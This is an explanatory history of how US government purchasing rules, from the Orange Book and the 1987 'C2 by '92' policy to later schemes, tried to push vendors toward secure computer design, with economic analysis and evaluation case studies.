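# Government purchasing rules and the adoption of secure design, from "C2 by '92" to AI contracts

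## How a purchasing rule is meant to change product design

A procurement mandate is a rule that bars government agencies from buying or using a product unless it meets a stated requirement. Since the 1980s, the United States government has used such rules to push computer companies toward safer products. A 1987 policy, known as "C2 by '92", set a minimum security grade for the multiuser computers that agencies ran. Later rules covered encryption (FIPS 140), cloud services (FedRAMP) and suppliers' software development. In 2025 and 2026, agencies began writing terms for artificial intelligence into their contracts. The idea behind these rules is that the federal government is a large enough customer to get vendors to build in protection that the rest of the market does not pay for.

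### Why the market underpays for security

A buyer can try out a program's speed and features but cannot see whether an intruder could get past its access controls. The vendor usually knows more about that than the buyer does. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to analyze how such a gap in knowledge affects a market. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson applied the argument to security products in *Why Information Security is Hard*.

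In Anderson's simpler version of the car example, a market holds 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer facing even odds will offer $2,000, but no owner of a good car accepts that, so only lemons come up for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

In Akerlof's own model, trade stops completely, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price p, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so a buyer will pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than p, so no car sells at any price.

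A software vendor who spends heavily on security therefore has to sell at about the same price as one who does not. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a 1991 study that cited Akerlof ten years before Anderson did, found vendors in this position. Vendors told the study committee that customers described the security they wanted but never said they would refuse a product without it. The first company to bring out a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before buyers expected that protection as standard.

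Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, and licensing or certification among the institutions that repair markets of this kind. Software has come with few guarantees, since the typical licence that the National Academies described limited the customer to a refund, a replacement disk or the repair of substantial errors. Brand names work because a disappointed customer can go elsewhere next time, but Anderson pointed out that switching software is expensive. That leaves certification, which most purchasing rules rely on in some form.

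Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) raises a decent objection to the whole lemons analogy. It argues that sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers, so the market is one for "silver bullets" rather than lemons. Steven Lipner, who reviewed early federal security criteria and later led Microsoft's secure development program, gives the objection some support in *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024). He holds that nobody can reliably estimate how many vulnerabilities remain in a large commercial product. But a vendor knows whether it paid for a security review and whether it fixed what the reviewers found, and the customer doesn't. The lemons argument therefore still holds for the effort a vendor puts into security, but is weaker for how secure the product turns out to be.

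Better information would not solve every problem, either. Anderson, following the economist Hal Varian, observed that a computer owner might pay $100 to protect the machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers using it against somebody else. Anderson also thought it rational for vendors to ship early and fix security later, because the first product to attract many users tends to keep them.

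### How a mandate differs from other tools

Governments can also correct this through regulation, liability or voluntary guidance. Regulation covers sales to every customer. The National Academies compared secure software to seat restraints and emission controls in cars, which few buyers asked for and which became universal because governments required them. Liability applies after the damage is done. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) distinguishes liability created by regulation from tort liability, under which an injured party sues the vendor. Lipner opposes tort liability, arguing that it would bring an "avalanche" of lawsuits because even careful vendors ship flaws they could not have found. Voluntary guidance is the least demanding option, and vendors can ignore it without penalty. SWP (2026), a German policy institute, finds that software vendors still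 have little incentive to invest in security and calls for regulation.

A procurement mandate binds agencies, but vendors can ignore it and sell to everyone else. That is its main weakness, but it also makes the mandate comparatively easy to adopt, because the government is only setting terms for its own purchases. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court described Congress as exercising its authority to set the conditions for government purchases. Presidents can also set conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* traces their power to a 1949 statute that lets them issue policies promoting "economy" or "efficiency" in procurement. This power has limits, and opponents have challenged several such orders in court.

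To have any effect, a mandate needs a written requirement, a way to check whether a product meets it, and a buyer who will refuse a product that doesn't.

The written requirement has to be in force, and that can take years. Nick Leiserson, in *F5, SolarWinds, and the Lethargy of the FAR Council*, describes software security rules that had sat for more than three years with the council that writes the government's purchasing regulation, despite an executive order and two national strategies. How well products are checked depends a lot on who pays the examiner. Anderson argued that a vendor who pays for its own evaluation will shop around for the most lenient laboratory.

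Refusing a product that doesn't meet the rule may be the hardest part, because the official then has to do without it. The National Academies found that even agencies that nominally required security-rated products tended to buy whatever was available and fitted their existing equipment. Vendors had noticed that the lack of a rating did not detectably hurt sales.

### What the requirement can ask for

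Engineers have long had a fair idea of what a secure product should look like. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, four of which matter most for the history of purchasing rules:

- Least privilege: every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. A program that prints documents has no business reading the payroll file.
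- Complete mediation: the system should check every access to every object. If a manager withdraws an employee's permission at noon, the employee's next attempt to read the file should fail, even in a session opened that morning.
- Economy of mechanism: the design should be as small and simple as possible. A few thousand lines that make all the access decisions are something a reviewer can read from end to end.
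- Fail-safe defaults: access should depend on permission, with refusal as the starting point. A new file stays private until its owner shares it.

A protection mechanism should be small enough for somebody to inspect its code, because ordinary users do not look for improper ways in and so their use does not reveal the holes. A system should also refuse access by default, because a design mistake then locks out a legitimate user, who complains, while the same mistake in a system that allows access by default lets somebody in, and perhaps nobody hears of it.

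Smith (2012) judged in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Cost may partly explain the difference, since a vendor can often trim permissions in a finished product but usually has to rebuild a large product to make it small.

A purchasing rule can also require security features, assurance, or both. A feature is something the product does, such as requiring a password or logging who opened which file. Assurance is evidence that the feature works and that an attacker cannot bypass it. The top two classes in the Orange Book, the Defense Department's 1983 scheme for grading operating systems, illustrate the difference. According to the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991), the highest class, A1, required no features beyond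 those of the class below it, B3, but it required more assurance: a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the design, and an analysis connecting them.

Features are much easier to write into a contract than assurance, because an examiner can check a feature directly, for example by logging in and looking at the audit record. Assurance involves what Saltzer and Schroeder called a "negative kind of requirement", since showing that a system prevents all unauthorized use means showing that no way in exists, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Lipner concludes from decades of government evaluation schemes that outside certification has worked only for narrow, well-defined features such as encryption. The National Research Council saw another drawback of checklists in the Orange Book process, which gave vendors no credit for protection beyond the listed requirements.

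### The vendor's decision

Suppose the requirement is clear and the agencies mean it. Whether a vendor complies then comes down to money. Let R be the product's revenue over the period in which the vendor wants its costs back, g the share of that revenue that comes from government buyers bound by the rule, and m the profit margin on those sales. Let C be the cost of compliance, including the sales lost to delay. The vendor complies if

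g × m × R > C

In a hypothetical case, a product brings in $1 billion of revenue in a year, 5% of it from the government, at a 40% margin. The profit at stake is 0.05 × 0.40 × $1 billion, or $20 million. A $7 million retrofit that met the requirement, say by adding audit logs and individual logins, would be worth doing, but a $60 million redesign would not. The redesign would pay for itself within the year only if the government's share were above 15%, or over a longer period if the vendor trusted the rule to last more than three years.

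Delay quickly reduces this gain. If government sales have to wait six months for an examiner's approval, the vendor loses $10 million of the $20 million, which raises the effective cost of the retrofit to $17 million. With an eight-month wait, the retrofit is no longer profitable. Holding back the release for all customers would lose about $33 million of profit a month, so a sensible vendor sells to its other customers first and seeks approval afterwards.

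Weak enforcement undermines the requirement as much as delay does. In the formula, a vendor that fails the requirement loses all its government sales. If agencies grant exceptions for three out of four purchases, only $5 million is at stake, and even the cheap retrofit is no longer worth paying for.

A vendor can comply by changing its standard product or by maintaining a separate government edition, and it will pick the cheaper option. Only the first improves the product that everybody else buys. Suppose the separate edition would cost $10 million. The $7 million retrofit of the standard product is cheaper, so all customers get the new protection. But if the new controls slow the product down and drive away 2% of the $950 million in other sales, the vendor loses a further $7.6 million in profit, and changing the standard product costs $14.6 million in total. The government edition is then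 cheaper, and other customers don't get the new protection. Cloud companies have often chosen to maintain separate government editions of their services.

Larry Allen, a procurement consultant, put federal purchases at about $12.2 billion of a $474.6 billion world market for business software in 2022, which would make g 2.6%. In *Procurement Rules Aren't the Sustainability Answer*, he concluded that the government is too small a customer to steer the industry. On the illustrative figures, however, a 2.6% share would leave $10.4 million at stake, which still covers the retrofit. The effect of a rule therefore also depends on what it costs the vendor to comply, and a world average is a poor guide to a vendor that depends on defense work. The small share does suggest that expensive requirements will mostly fail. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, reached a similar conclusion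 about the 1980s and 1990s, when government "did not represent a sufficient market" to change fundamentally how vendors built their products.

Research on environmental purchasing supports the same conclusion about cost. Lundberg and Marklund, in *Public procurement as an environmental policy instrument of control*, warn that where adaptation is expensive, too few suppliers may adjust for the rule to achieve much. There is some evidence, though, that public buying can also influence private buyers. Researchers at IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University in Sweden, found cases in which private buyers adopted practices from public procurement, but stressed that the result depended heavily on other policies and on the market. If private software buyers did the same, the effective g would be larger than the government's own share. However, they would first have to care about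 the requirement, and they cannot observe a product's security any better than the government can.

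## 1979–1986: The Defense Department grades commercial operating systems

Through most of the 1970s, the Defense Department tried to get secure computers by paying for their design. Its offices had begun to share large machines among many users at once, and some wanted to keep files with different classification levels on the same machine. A Pentagon computing center, for instance, wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that other staff would run on Top Secret data. In 1972, a panel of experts advised the Air Force to build such systems around a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every access to information, resists tampering by other programs, and is small enough to analyze completely.

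The most ambitious attempt was Project Guardian, which aimed to rebuild Multics around a mechanism of this kind. Multics was a time-sharing system from MIT that Honeywell sold commercially. *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history by the former Multics developer Van Vleck and his colleagues, puts the most privileged part of the system at about 44,000 lines of code in 1974. Prototypes suggested that the project could halve this core, but with a noticeable loss of speed. The Air Force never fully funded the work, and by 1976 the funding had collapsed. According to Lipner, who took part in the Air Force research, some senior executives there believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving.

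Steve Walker had helped fund Guardian from ARPA, the department's research agency. In 1978 he moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he ran the Computer Security Initiative. Under this program, the department would write security criteria, and computer companies would meet them in the products they sold to all customers. Lipner could not establish exactly what changed Walker's mind, but maintenance costs were probably part of the reason. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that the department's custom-built systems became fragile as manufacturers discontinued the hardware and the original developers moved on. Vendors also found grading less intrusive than building to government specifications. From 1979, Walker held public seminars where vendors met the people drafting the criteria, and teams of experts privately advised vendors on products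 still in development.

In 1981 the department set up a Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency to do the grading. The Center evaluated vendors' products for free and published the results in an Evaluated Products List.

### From Nibaldi's levels to the Orange Book

Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a government-funded research organization, wrote the first full proposal in October 1979. It had seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Every level from 2 up required mandatory access control, in which the system enforces security labels that users cannot override. Level 6 required analysis of the compiled program, which Nibaldi expected to remain infeasible throughout the 1980s. Few commercial products had mandatory controls, so most could have reached level 1 at best.

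The drafters then argued over whether to have levels. Another MITRE report proposed letting each developer choose from menus of features and assurances to suit the application. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, had worked in military purchasing and objected that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare competing technical designs. He argued that they needed a short ordered scale and a list of the products that had reached each level. Schell won. Schaefer, who joined the Center as chief scientist in 1982 and helped to write the criteria, still thought two decades later that the decision was right.

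A drawback of the ordered scale was that a product had to meet every requirement of a class and of all the classes below it. KVM/370, a high-security version of an IBM system, had the architecture and formal verification for the top grade. But its core could not distinguish between people sharing one virtual machine, so it could not meet the login and access rules of the lowest classes. Schaefer reckoned that it would have received a D.

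The Center released a first draft of the criteria in May 1982 and planned to finish by October. Comments from industry and government filled file drawers, and the final version came out in August 1983, with the orange cover that gave it the name Orange Book. The Center's managers then refused to reopen the wording because they feared losing the agreement of the military services. Schaefer found it painful to defend criteria that the staff already knew to be flawed. The Orange Book became a department-wide standard in December 1985.

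The 1982 draft also named an example for most classes:

| Class | What it required beyond the class below | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed every higher class | None |
| C1 | Login, and some way for users to keep others out of their files | Unix |
| C2 | Individual accountability, audit records, clearing of reused storage | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes |
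| B1 | Security labels and mandatory access control | An older operating system with labels added |
| B2 | Controls over everything in the system, a modular design, least privilege, a search for covert channels | Multics |
| B3 | A small core that checks every access | Multics as Project Guardian would have rebuilt it |
| A1 | No new features, but a formally specified and verified design | KVM/370, and Honeywell's SCOMP |

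The step from C to B matters most in this scheme. Classes C1 and C2 relied on discretionary access control, in which users decide who else may use their files. Suppose that an analyst runs a borrowed program that secretly copies the analyst's files to a place where anyone can read them. The program runs with the analyst's permissions, so the system allows it. From B1 up, every running program and every file also carried a label, made up of a level L, such as Secret, and a set of categories K, such as "nuclear". Two rules then applied:

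- A program may read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file) and K(program) contains all of K(file).
- A program may write to a file only if L(program) ≤ L(file) and K(file) contains all of K(program).

The second rule blocks the theft, because a program working at Secret cannot write to an unclassified file. Schaefer points out that the rule doesn't help if both files carry the same label.

Even with labels, one program can signal to another through a covert channel, a side effect that the first program causes and the second observes. For example, one program might fill and empty the disk while the other watches the free space. The Department of Defense (1985), in the second edition of the Orange Book, treated more than 100 bits per second as a high rate for a covert channel because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. One Multics developer wrote a tool that leaked data from Top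 Secret to Unclassified at up to 110 baud, about the same rate.

### What class C2 required

C2 had no labels and no search for covert channels. Its requirements were closer to what an ordinary business might want:

- **Login.** Each person had an individual identity and had to prove it, usually with a password, before doing anything else. The system also had to link that identity to every action it could audit.
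- **Access control over named objects.** Users could open or close a "named object", such as a file or program, to others, down to a single person. Only authorized users could give access to somebody who lacked it.
- **Audit.** The system had to be able to record logins, file openings, deletions and the actions of administrators, with the time, the user and whether the attempt succeeded. It also had to protect these records from tampering.
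- **Object reuse.** A user who received a block of memory or disk space could not find the previous user's data in it. Without this control, somebody could create an empty file and read what others had deleted.
- **Protection of the security code.** Other programs could not interfere with the code that enforced these rules, and the system needed a way to check that its hardware was working correctly.
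- **Testing.** The mechanisms had to work as documented, with no obvious way around them.
- **Documents.** The vendor supplied a user's guide, an administrator's manual, test plans and results, and a description of its "philosophy of protection" and of how the security modules connected.

A C2 grade provided little assurance. The Orange Book's guidelines called for at least two testers with computer science degrees to rerun the vendor's tests and devise at least five attacks. Testing had to extend over at least a month but could include as few as twenty hours of hands-on work.

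C2 also met Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles only in part. It fell short of fail-safe defaults because it required protection "either by explicit user action or by default", so a new file could start out open to everyone as long as its owner could close it. Mediation was incomplete because the vendor could limit the controls to "a defined subset" of the system's users, programs and files. B2 extended the controls to all of them. B2 was also the first class to require least privilege in the design of the security code itself, and only B3 required vendors to minimize that code's complexity. A vendor could therefore reach C2 by adding features to a large existing system without redesigning it.

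The National Research Council also criticized the choice of features. It found that the criteria barely covered networks and concentrated on preventing disclosure, with too little attention to data integrity, meaning protection against improper changes. A bank, for example, may care more about somebody altering an account than about somebody reading it.

### How an evaluation worked

An evaluation normally began before the product was finished. The vendor and the Center signed a confidentiality agreement, and the vendor explained its design. The Center's experts then pointed out weaknesses and suggested what grade to expect, and either side could stop there.

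For the formal stage, the vendor submitted a finished product with its documents. The Center assigned a team, which needed a working copy of the system, the source code and access to engineers who could answer detailed questions. The team checked the product against each requirement, deciding what the requirement meant for that product. It told the vendor about vulnerabilities as it found them, so the vendor could fix them before the evaluation ended. The Center then published a report and added the product and its grade to the list.

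Multics began this process for a B2 grade in December 1982. The drafters had written the B2 requirements with Multics in mind, and many people expected it to pass easily. Olin Sibert, a consultant on the evaluation team who knew the system well, expected the penetration tests to find nothing serious. On the evening after the first planning session, he wrote an attack that worked. From February to July 1984, the team investigated 84 suspected flaws and confirmed 70. Most were harmless, but five would have let an ordinary user take over the system. All five were programming errors that Honeywell could easily fix, and Sibert did not think they reflected badly on the design.

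Sibert estimated that the search took one to two person-years. A C2 evaluation that did only the minimum testing would have had little chance of finding flaws like these.

The evaluators worried more about what Multics lacked. For example, it kept no record of successful file accesses, and Honeywell had few tests of the security features and incomplete design documents. Schaefer thought the evaluators were going out of their way to find fault and called their resistance a revolt. According to Van Vleck's history, Sibert answered that senior staff remembered the system too fondly, that the missing items were explicit requirements, and that if the authors had meant something else, "they should have written it differently".

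Multics received its B2 rating in 1985, based partly on promises of future tests and documents. The final report came out in June 1986. The makers of Multics cancelled the product that same month, and much of the promised work never happened.

### The RACF case

The Center's first results surprised vendors. The draft had used RACF, an IBM product that added access controls to the company's mainframe operating system, as an example of C2, but in 1984 the Center graded it C1. At about the same time, the Center gave a C2 to ACF2, a competing add-on for the same operating system.

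Lipner and Schaefer disagree about the reason for the grade. Lipner had reviewed the drafts and worked for Digital Equipment, one of IBM's competitors. He attributes the grade to object reuse, based on discussions from the time, because the available documents give no reason. RACF did not clear old data from reused storage, and IBM's engineers thought that doing so would slow the machine too much. ACF2 included this control. Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, remembers that the problem was auditing, which IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off to improve performance.

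Class C1 required neither control, so a failure on either would explain the grade. The Orange Book's wording fits Lipner's version somewhat better. The 1985 text required a system to be *able* to keep audit records and to let administrators choose whose actions to record, which seems compatible with an option to turn auditing off. It made no such allowance for leftover data. But Schaefer was much closer to the decision, and both accounts may be right.

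In either version, IBM balked at a control that would have slowed its customers' machines. Schaefer recalls that the Center was more embarrassed than IBM. No other product ever received a C1. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report IBM MVS/ESA* (1990) records that IBM returned for evaluation with a later version of the mainframe operating system itself.

### Arguments over words and documents

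The object reuse requirement was clear, but vendors had more trouble with phrases such as "named objects". The Orange Book gave files and programs as examples, but an operating system also has channels through which running programs pass data to each other. If such a channel counted as a named object, the vendor had to add access control and audit to it, which could mean changing code throughout the system. The evaluators had a reasonable case too, because two users can pass information through an uncontrolled channel as easily as through a file. Vendors and evaluators also argued over how far login and audit should apply to computer operators, who could walk up to the machine and pick up its printouts.

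Lipner traces many of these arguments to the drafting. The authors had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people had to apply what they wrote. Schaefer admits that even the authors often gave different answers when asked what a phrase meant. No contract lawyer or procurement officer had reviewed the text.

The Center's evaluators responded by recording their interpretations and treating them as precedents, much as a court does. They wanted to treat every vendor alike, and could hardly do so by asking the authors each time. But an interpretation took weeks, months or sometimes years to settle, and until then a later ruling might overturn any advice the evaluators gave vendors. New interpretations also tended to add requirements, which people in the field called "criteria creep". In 1988, one contributor to the Center's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything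 which the evaluation community feels may be relevant".

Earl Boebert, the Honeywell manager who had proposed the Multics evaluation to his superiors, thought that no process of this kind could avoid the problem. Attackers improve, so an interpretation from 1981 is too lenient by 1983. If the Center kept the old interpretation, it would approve outdated protection. If it tightened the interpretation, the second vendor would have to spend more than the first to earn the same grade, unless the Center made the first vendor repeat the evaluation.

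Vendors and evaluators had a similar dispute over design documents. The C2 criteria required only a description of the philosophy of protection and of how modules connected. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were demanding much fuller documents for C2 and B1 products, which Lipner presents as a change in the rules. Vendors thought this was excessive for commercial-grade security. They hired staff or contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own developers did not use.

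The evaluators said that they could not judge a system they did not understand, and many vendors' existing documents were incomplete or out of date. The 1985 edition gave them some support, since an appendix listed "complete design documentation" among the things a vendor had to provide for a formal evaluation. A vendor who had read only the C2 chapter would have missed it. The demand was reasonable for the evaluators' purposes, but it made compliance more expensive without improving the product.

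Evaluations were also slow. By the time a product got its grade, the vendor was usually selling a version several releases newer, which nobody had evaluated. Some vendors gave up because their hardware had become obsolete while they waited.

### The expected climb

The Center added the discretionary classes because most existing products had no mandatory controls. It accepted a weak C2 because it expected vendors to move past it quickly, add labels to reach B1, and then begin the serious work of building B2 to A1 systems. Its staff nicknamed B1 "training wheels" and designed the lowest class of each division to be within reach of a product at the top of the division below.

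This plan assumed that customers would ask for the higher grades. But according to Van Vleck, under the directive that governed the Center, a place on the list was supposed to have no effect on purchasing. Military buyers began to write Orange Book grades into their tenders anyway. When the Air Force asked for a B2 system, a procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics qualified. Other offices demanded A1 for machines on which nearly every user had clearance for nearly all the data, where B1 would have been enough. At least one asked for A2, a class that the drafters had dropped before publication. Schaefer and his colleagues ended up advising customers to ask for lower grades. Agencies had no general obligation to buy graded products until 1987, when a new rule required only C2.

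## 1987–1992: The "C2 by '92" rule

On 15 July 1987, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC), which set security policy for federal computer systems, issued its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*. The policy gave agencies five years to bring their shared computers up to class C2, and the deadline gave it the nickname "C2 by '92".

Lipner suggests that the Computer Security Center settled for C2, which it had meant as a first step, because so few products had finished an evaluation. The Center hoped that government demand for C2 systems would bring in more vendors.

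### What the policy required

The policy applied to any system with several users if some of them were not authorized to see all the classified or sensitive information on it. For example, it covered a payroll computer if each clerk was authorized to see only one office's records. Single-user machines and systems whose users were all authorized to see everything were exempt. The policy covered executive branch agencies and the contractors who processed such information for them.

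Every covered system had to provide "controlled access protection", which the policy defined as class C2. The deadline applied to systems already in use as well as to new purchases, so an agency with an old mainframe had to upgrade it, replace it or obtain an exception.

An agency could make an exception where stronger security would be too expensive, technically unsound or disruptive to its work. The agency's own approving official made the decision and had to document what harm compliance would do and what the agency would do instead. Agency heads were supposed to keep reducing the need for exceptions, but the policy set no deadline for ending them.

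NTISSC gave no outside body the power to enforce the policy. Agency heads were responsible for carrying it out in their own agencies. They did not have to report how many systems complied or how many exceptions they had granted, and they faced no stated penalty for missing the deadline.

### Congress narrows the rule

Within six months, Congress had removed much of the rule's coverage of civilian systems. The Computer Security Act of 1987, which became law in January 1988, put the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, in charge of security standards for most unclassified federal systems. NIST's *Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Trusted Systems Technology* (1990) told agencies that the 1987 policy did not apply to those systems and that no other binding policy did. NIST still recommended C2 features as a minimum for shared systems that needed access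 control, but it wanted each agency to choose controls based on its own risk analysis. Lipner describes the rule as covering national security information, which is narrower than the 1987 text but close to what the rule still covered after the Act.

The Defense Department kept its own deadline for sensitive unclassified systems. Its *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988) required C2 features by 1992 wherever a risk assessment called for at least that class. This preserved much of the rule's reach. In a 1988 survey by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, 72 agencies listed 53,443 sensitive systems, and more than 97% of them belonged to the Defense Department. INPUT's *Federal Computer Security Market, 1992-1997* (1992), a market study that cites the survey, cautions that this may overstate the department's share, because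 many civilian agencies counted several systems as one.

The defense version also allowed more exceptions. It normally excluded computers on which every user had clearance for all the data and a need to see it, personal computers that could not support the controls, and computers embedded in larger equipment. If adding C2 features to an existing system would cost too much or take too long, the approving official could accept physical or administrative safeguards instead. Only the head of the military service or defense agency, or a senior official appointed by the head, could grant a full exception. The department had to review each exception whenever the system came up for reapproval, at least every three years.

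### Buying C2 without a grade

The policy required C2 protection but not a product from the Center's Evaluated Products List, and procurement law made it hard for agencies to insist on one. Johnson (1994), in *A Guide to Procurement of Single and Connected Systems*, told buyers that they could not require a listed product in a tender. The list was short and the government controlled entry to it, so requiring a listed product would discriminate against other bidders. A losing bidder could then protest and perhaps overturn the award.

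Buyers could not specify "a B2 system", because only an evaluated product could have that grade. They had to list the individual requirements of the class and consider any bidder who offered to meet them. When comparing bids, they could still favor an evaluated product for its lower cost and risk.

An agency could therefore comply by using a system that the Center had never examined. Baker's guide *Assessing Controlled Access Protection*, which the Center published, explained how the Defense Department's own analysts should check such a system against the C2 requirements. This was an interim route for programs that had no suitable evaluated product or could not afford to move their software onto one.

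Agencies bought ungraded products for more demanding uses too. Sybase released its Secure Server database in February 1990, after working for five years toward class B1. The Air Force adopted it for a system that tracked airlift around the world, although the Center had not yet finished its criteria for databases. The National Academies expected that the Air Force would have used the product for a full year before the Center released any findings on it.

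### How far agencies complied

There appears to be no public, government-wide count of compliant systems or of exceptions. The National Academies committee compiled some of the best evidence from the period, a sample of 30 tenders from 1989, two years after the rule. Ten came from defense organizations and 20 from civilian agencies. Thirteen required access control and only six required auditing, although C2 includes both. Five stated no security requirements. Of the five defense tenders that cited official security standards, three named no Orange Book class. The sample is too small to show reliably how often tenders required C2, and the rule may not have covered some of the purchases, but C2 does not appear to have been a routine requirement.

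Some buyers asked for C2 and later dropped the requirement. An Air Force purchasing command did so in a tender for personal computers because no conforming machines were available. Vendors sometimes challenged strict security terms, arguing that such terms limited competition. Agencies short of money could list security as an option that did not count in scoring bids, which vendors took as a sign that the agency was not serious about security.

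In April 1992, three months before the deadline, INPUT reported that agencies were mostly considering security when they wrote specifications for new systems, but had more difficulty adding it to existing ones. It also cited a 1990 GAO review in which only one of 23 agencies had put the required security measures and training in place. That review concerned the Computer Security Act rather than C2, so it is indirect evidence at best.

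Installing the right software did not guarantee protection either. Between December 1992 and September 1993, just after the deadline, auditors examined four organizations that ran military payroll and accounting computers. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Over Operating System and Security Software* (1994), all four used commercial access-control packages for IBM mainframes. Three had set up the package incorrectly. The fourth used ACF2, a version of which had earned a C2 rating in 1984, and had installed it correctly except in two areas. All four also had weaknesses in the underlying operating system.

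The auditors concluded that a knowledgeable user could change pay records without leaving an audit trail, on systems that supported about $22.6 billion in payments a year. They found no sign that anyone had. They were not testing for C2, but access control and audit records are two of C2's main features, and these organizations had paid for both.

### The supply of evaluated products

Lipner's count of completed evaluations shows how vendors responded:

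| Year | C2 | B1 | B2 and above | All grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1986 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 (including one C1) |
| 1987 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1988 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1989 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1990 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1991 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1992 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1993 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1994 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 1995 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 1996–1998 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Total | 32 | 28 | 15 | 76 |

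By the end of 1990, the Center had completed 12 C2 evaluations. Multics and SCOMP, Honeywell's secure minicomputer, were still the only general-purpose systems with a grade of B2 or above.

The National Academies reported a widespread belief that the 1987 rule had stimulated production of C2 systems. The yearly figures only weakly support this. In 1991 and 1992, the last two years before the deadline passed, the Center finished just two C2 evaluations. The peak came in 1994, two years after the deadline, and more of that year's evaluations ended in a B1 rating than a C2.

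The peak could have come late even if the rule worked. Vendors took about three to six years to bring a product to market, so a company that started work on C2 in 1988 could have finished in 1994. The Center was also short of experienced evaluators and completed only about five evaluations a year around 1990. A member of its staff told the National Academies committee, "We don't speed things up." The low totals up to 1993 may therefore reflect the Center's staffing more than vendors' interest.

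The totals also overstate the number of secure products. Some vendors had successive versions of a product evaluated, and the totals count each version separately. Honeywell's SCOMP, for example, accounts for several of the 15 evaluations at B2 or above. A few other entries are databases or network components rather than operating systems.

### Why demand "worked by default"

Lipner nevertheless thinks the rule succeeded on the demand side, where it "worked by default". Most vendors submitted their standard operating system for a C2 evaluation instead of building a special government edition. Eventually government customers could hardly find a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. Purchasing officers did not need to know about the rule or turn down a better or cheaper product because of it.

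Vendors could do this because C2 needed no redesign and private customers had some use for its features. The National Academies found that corporate security officers spent most of their time on employees who misused their legitimate access, such as one who took a fee for reducing customers' bills. These officers most wanted detailed logs and better tools for searching them. In the vendor's decision formula, compliance had a modest cost and might also help sell the product to other customers.

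It is harder to say how much of this the rule caused, and Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway. Access-control packages for IBM mainframes had appeared in the 1970s and early 1980s, before the Orange Book, as more companies let many users share a machine. But one market analyst cited by the National Academies attributed most sales of these packages to organizations that federal or state regulations required to install security controls. There was commercial demand for C2 features, but government rules, not only the C2 rule, seem to have produced a good part of it.

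### Why the higher grades failed

Above B1, the extra sales did not justify the expense for vendors. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP, which never broke even. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 grade would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3. Honeywell gave up further mathematical verification and aimed for B3.

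Digital Equipment conceived an A1 system for its VAX computers in 1981, had a research prototype running by 1984 and began full trials at outside sites in late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the common office network, and potential customers complained. The design also assumed that many people would share one computer, but much of the market had moved to individual workstations.

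Lipner, the responsible manager, cancelled the project in 1990. Digital had plans to fix these problems but was not convinced that sales would repay the cost, though some of the people involved thought there were enough potential users. IBM made a similar choice. In the mid-1980s it had built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, but it gave the product to Steve Walker's consulting company, Trusted Information Systems, rather than continue to market it.

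MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle behind these failures. A high grade took years of extra development and evaluation, so the product was expensive and already dated when it went on sale. This tempted agencies to buy cheaper, more modern products, and some waived or weakened the security requirements in their own tenders. Secure products then became even more expensive because their costs were spread over few sales.

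Export controls also discouraged vendors from building systems in the top two classes, B3 and A1. The government reviewed foreign sales of these systems case by case, and major vendors often did half or more of their business abroad. According to the National Academies, officials had granted every application over the previous three years, about 15 a year. Vendors still objected to the delay and uncertainty, and none would risk putting a mainstream product under the same licensing process as munitions. The controls did not apply to B2 systems, so they cannot explain what happened to IBM's Xenix.

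More generally, private companies had little use for the security labels that every class from B1 up required. Labels suited organizations that already classified their documents and cleared their staff, and few companies did either. Some companies may have wanted the features without recognizing them in the Orange Book. The National Academies mention a customer who told a salesman that he did not need the Orange Book's features, then described mandatory access control and complete auditing in his own words and asked for both. But Lipner thinks it was evident by 1990 that commercial customers would not use mandatory controls.

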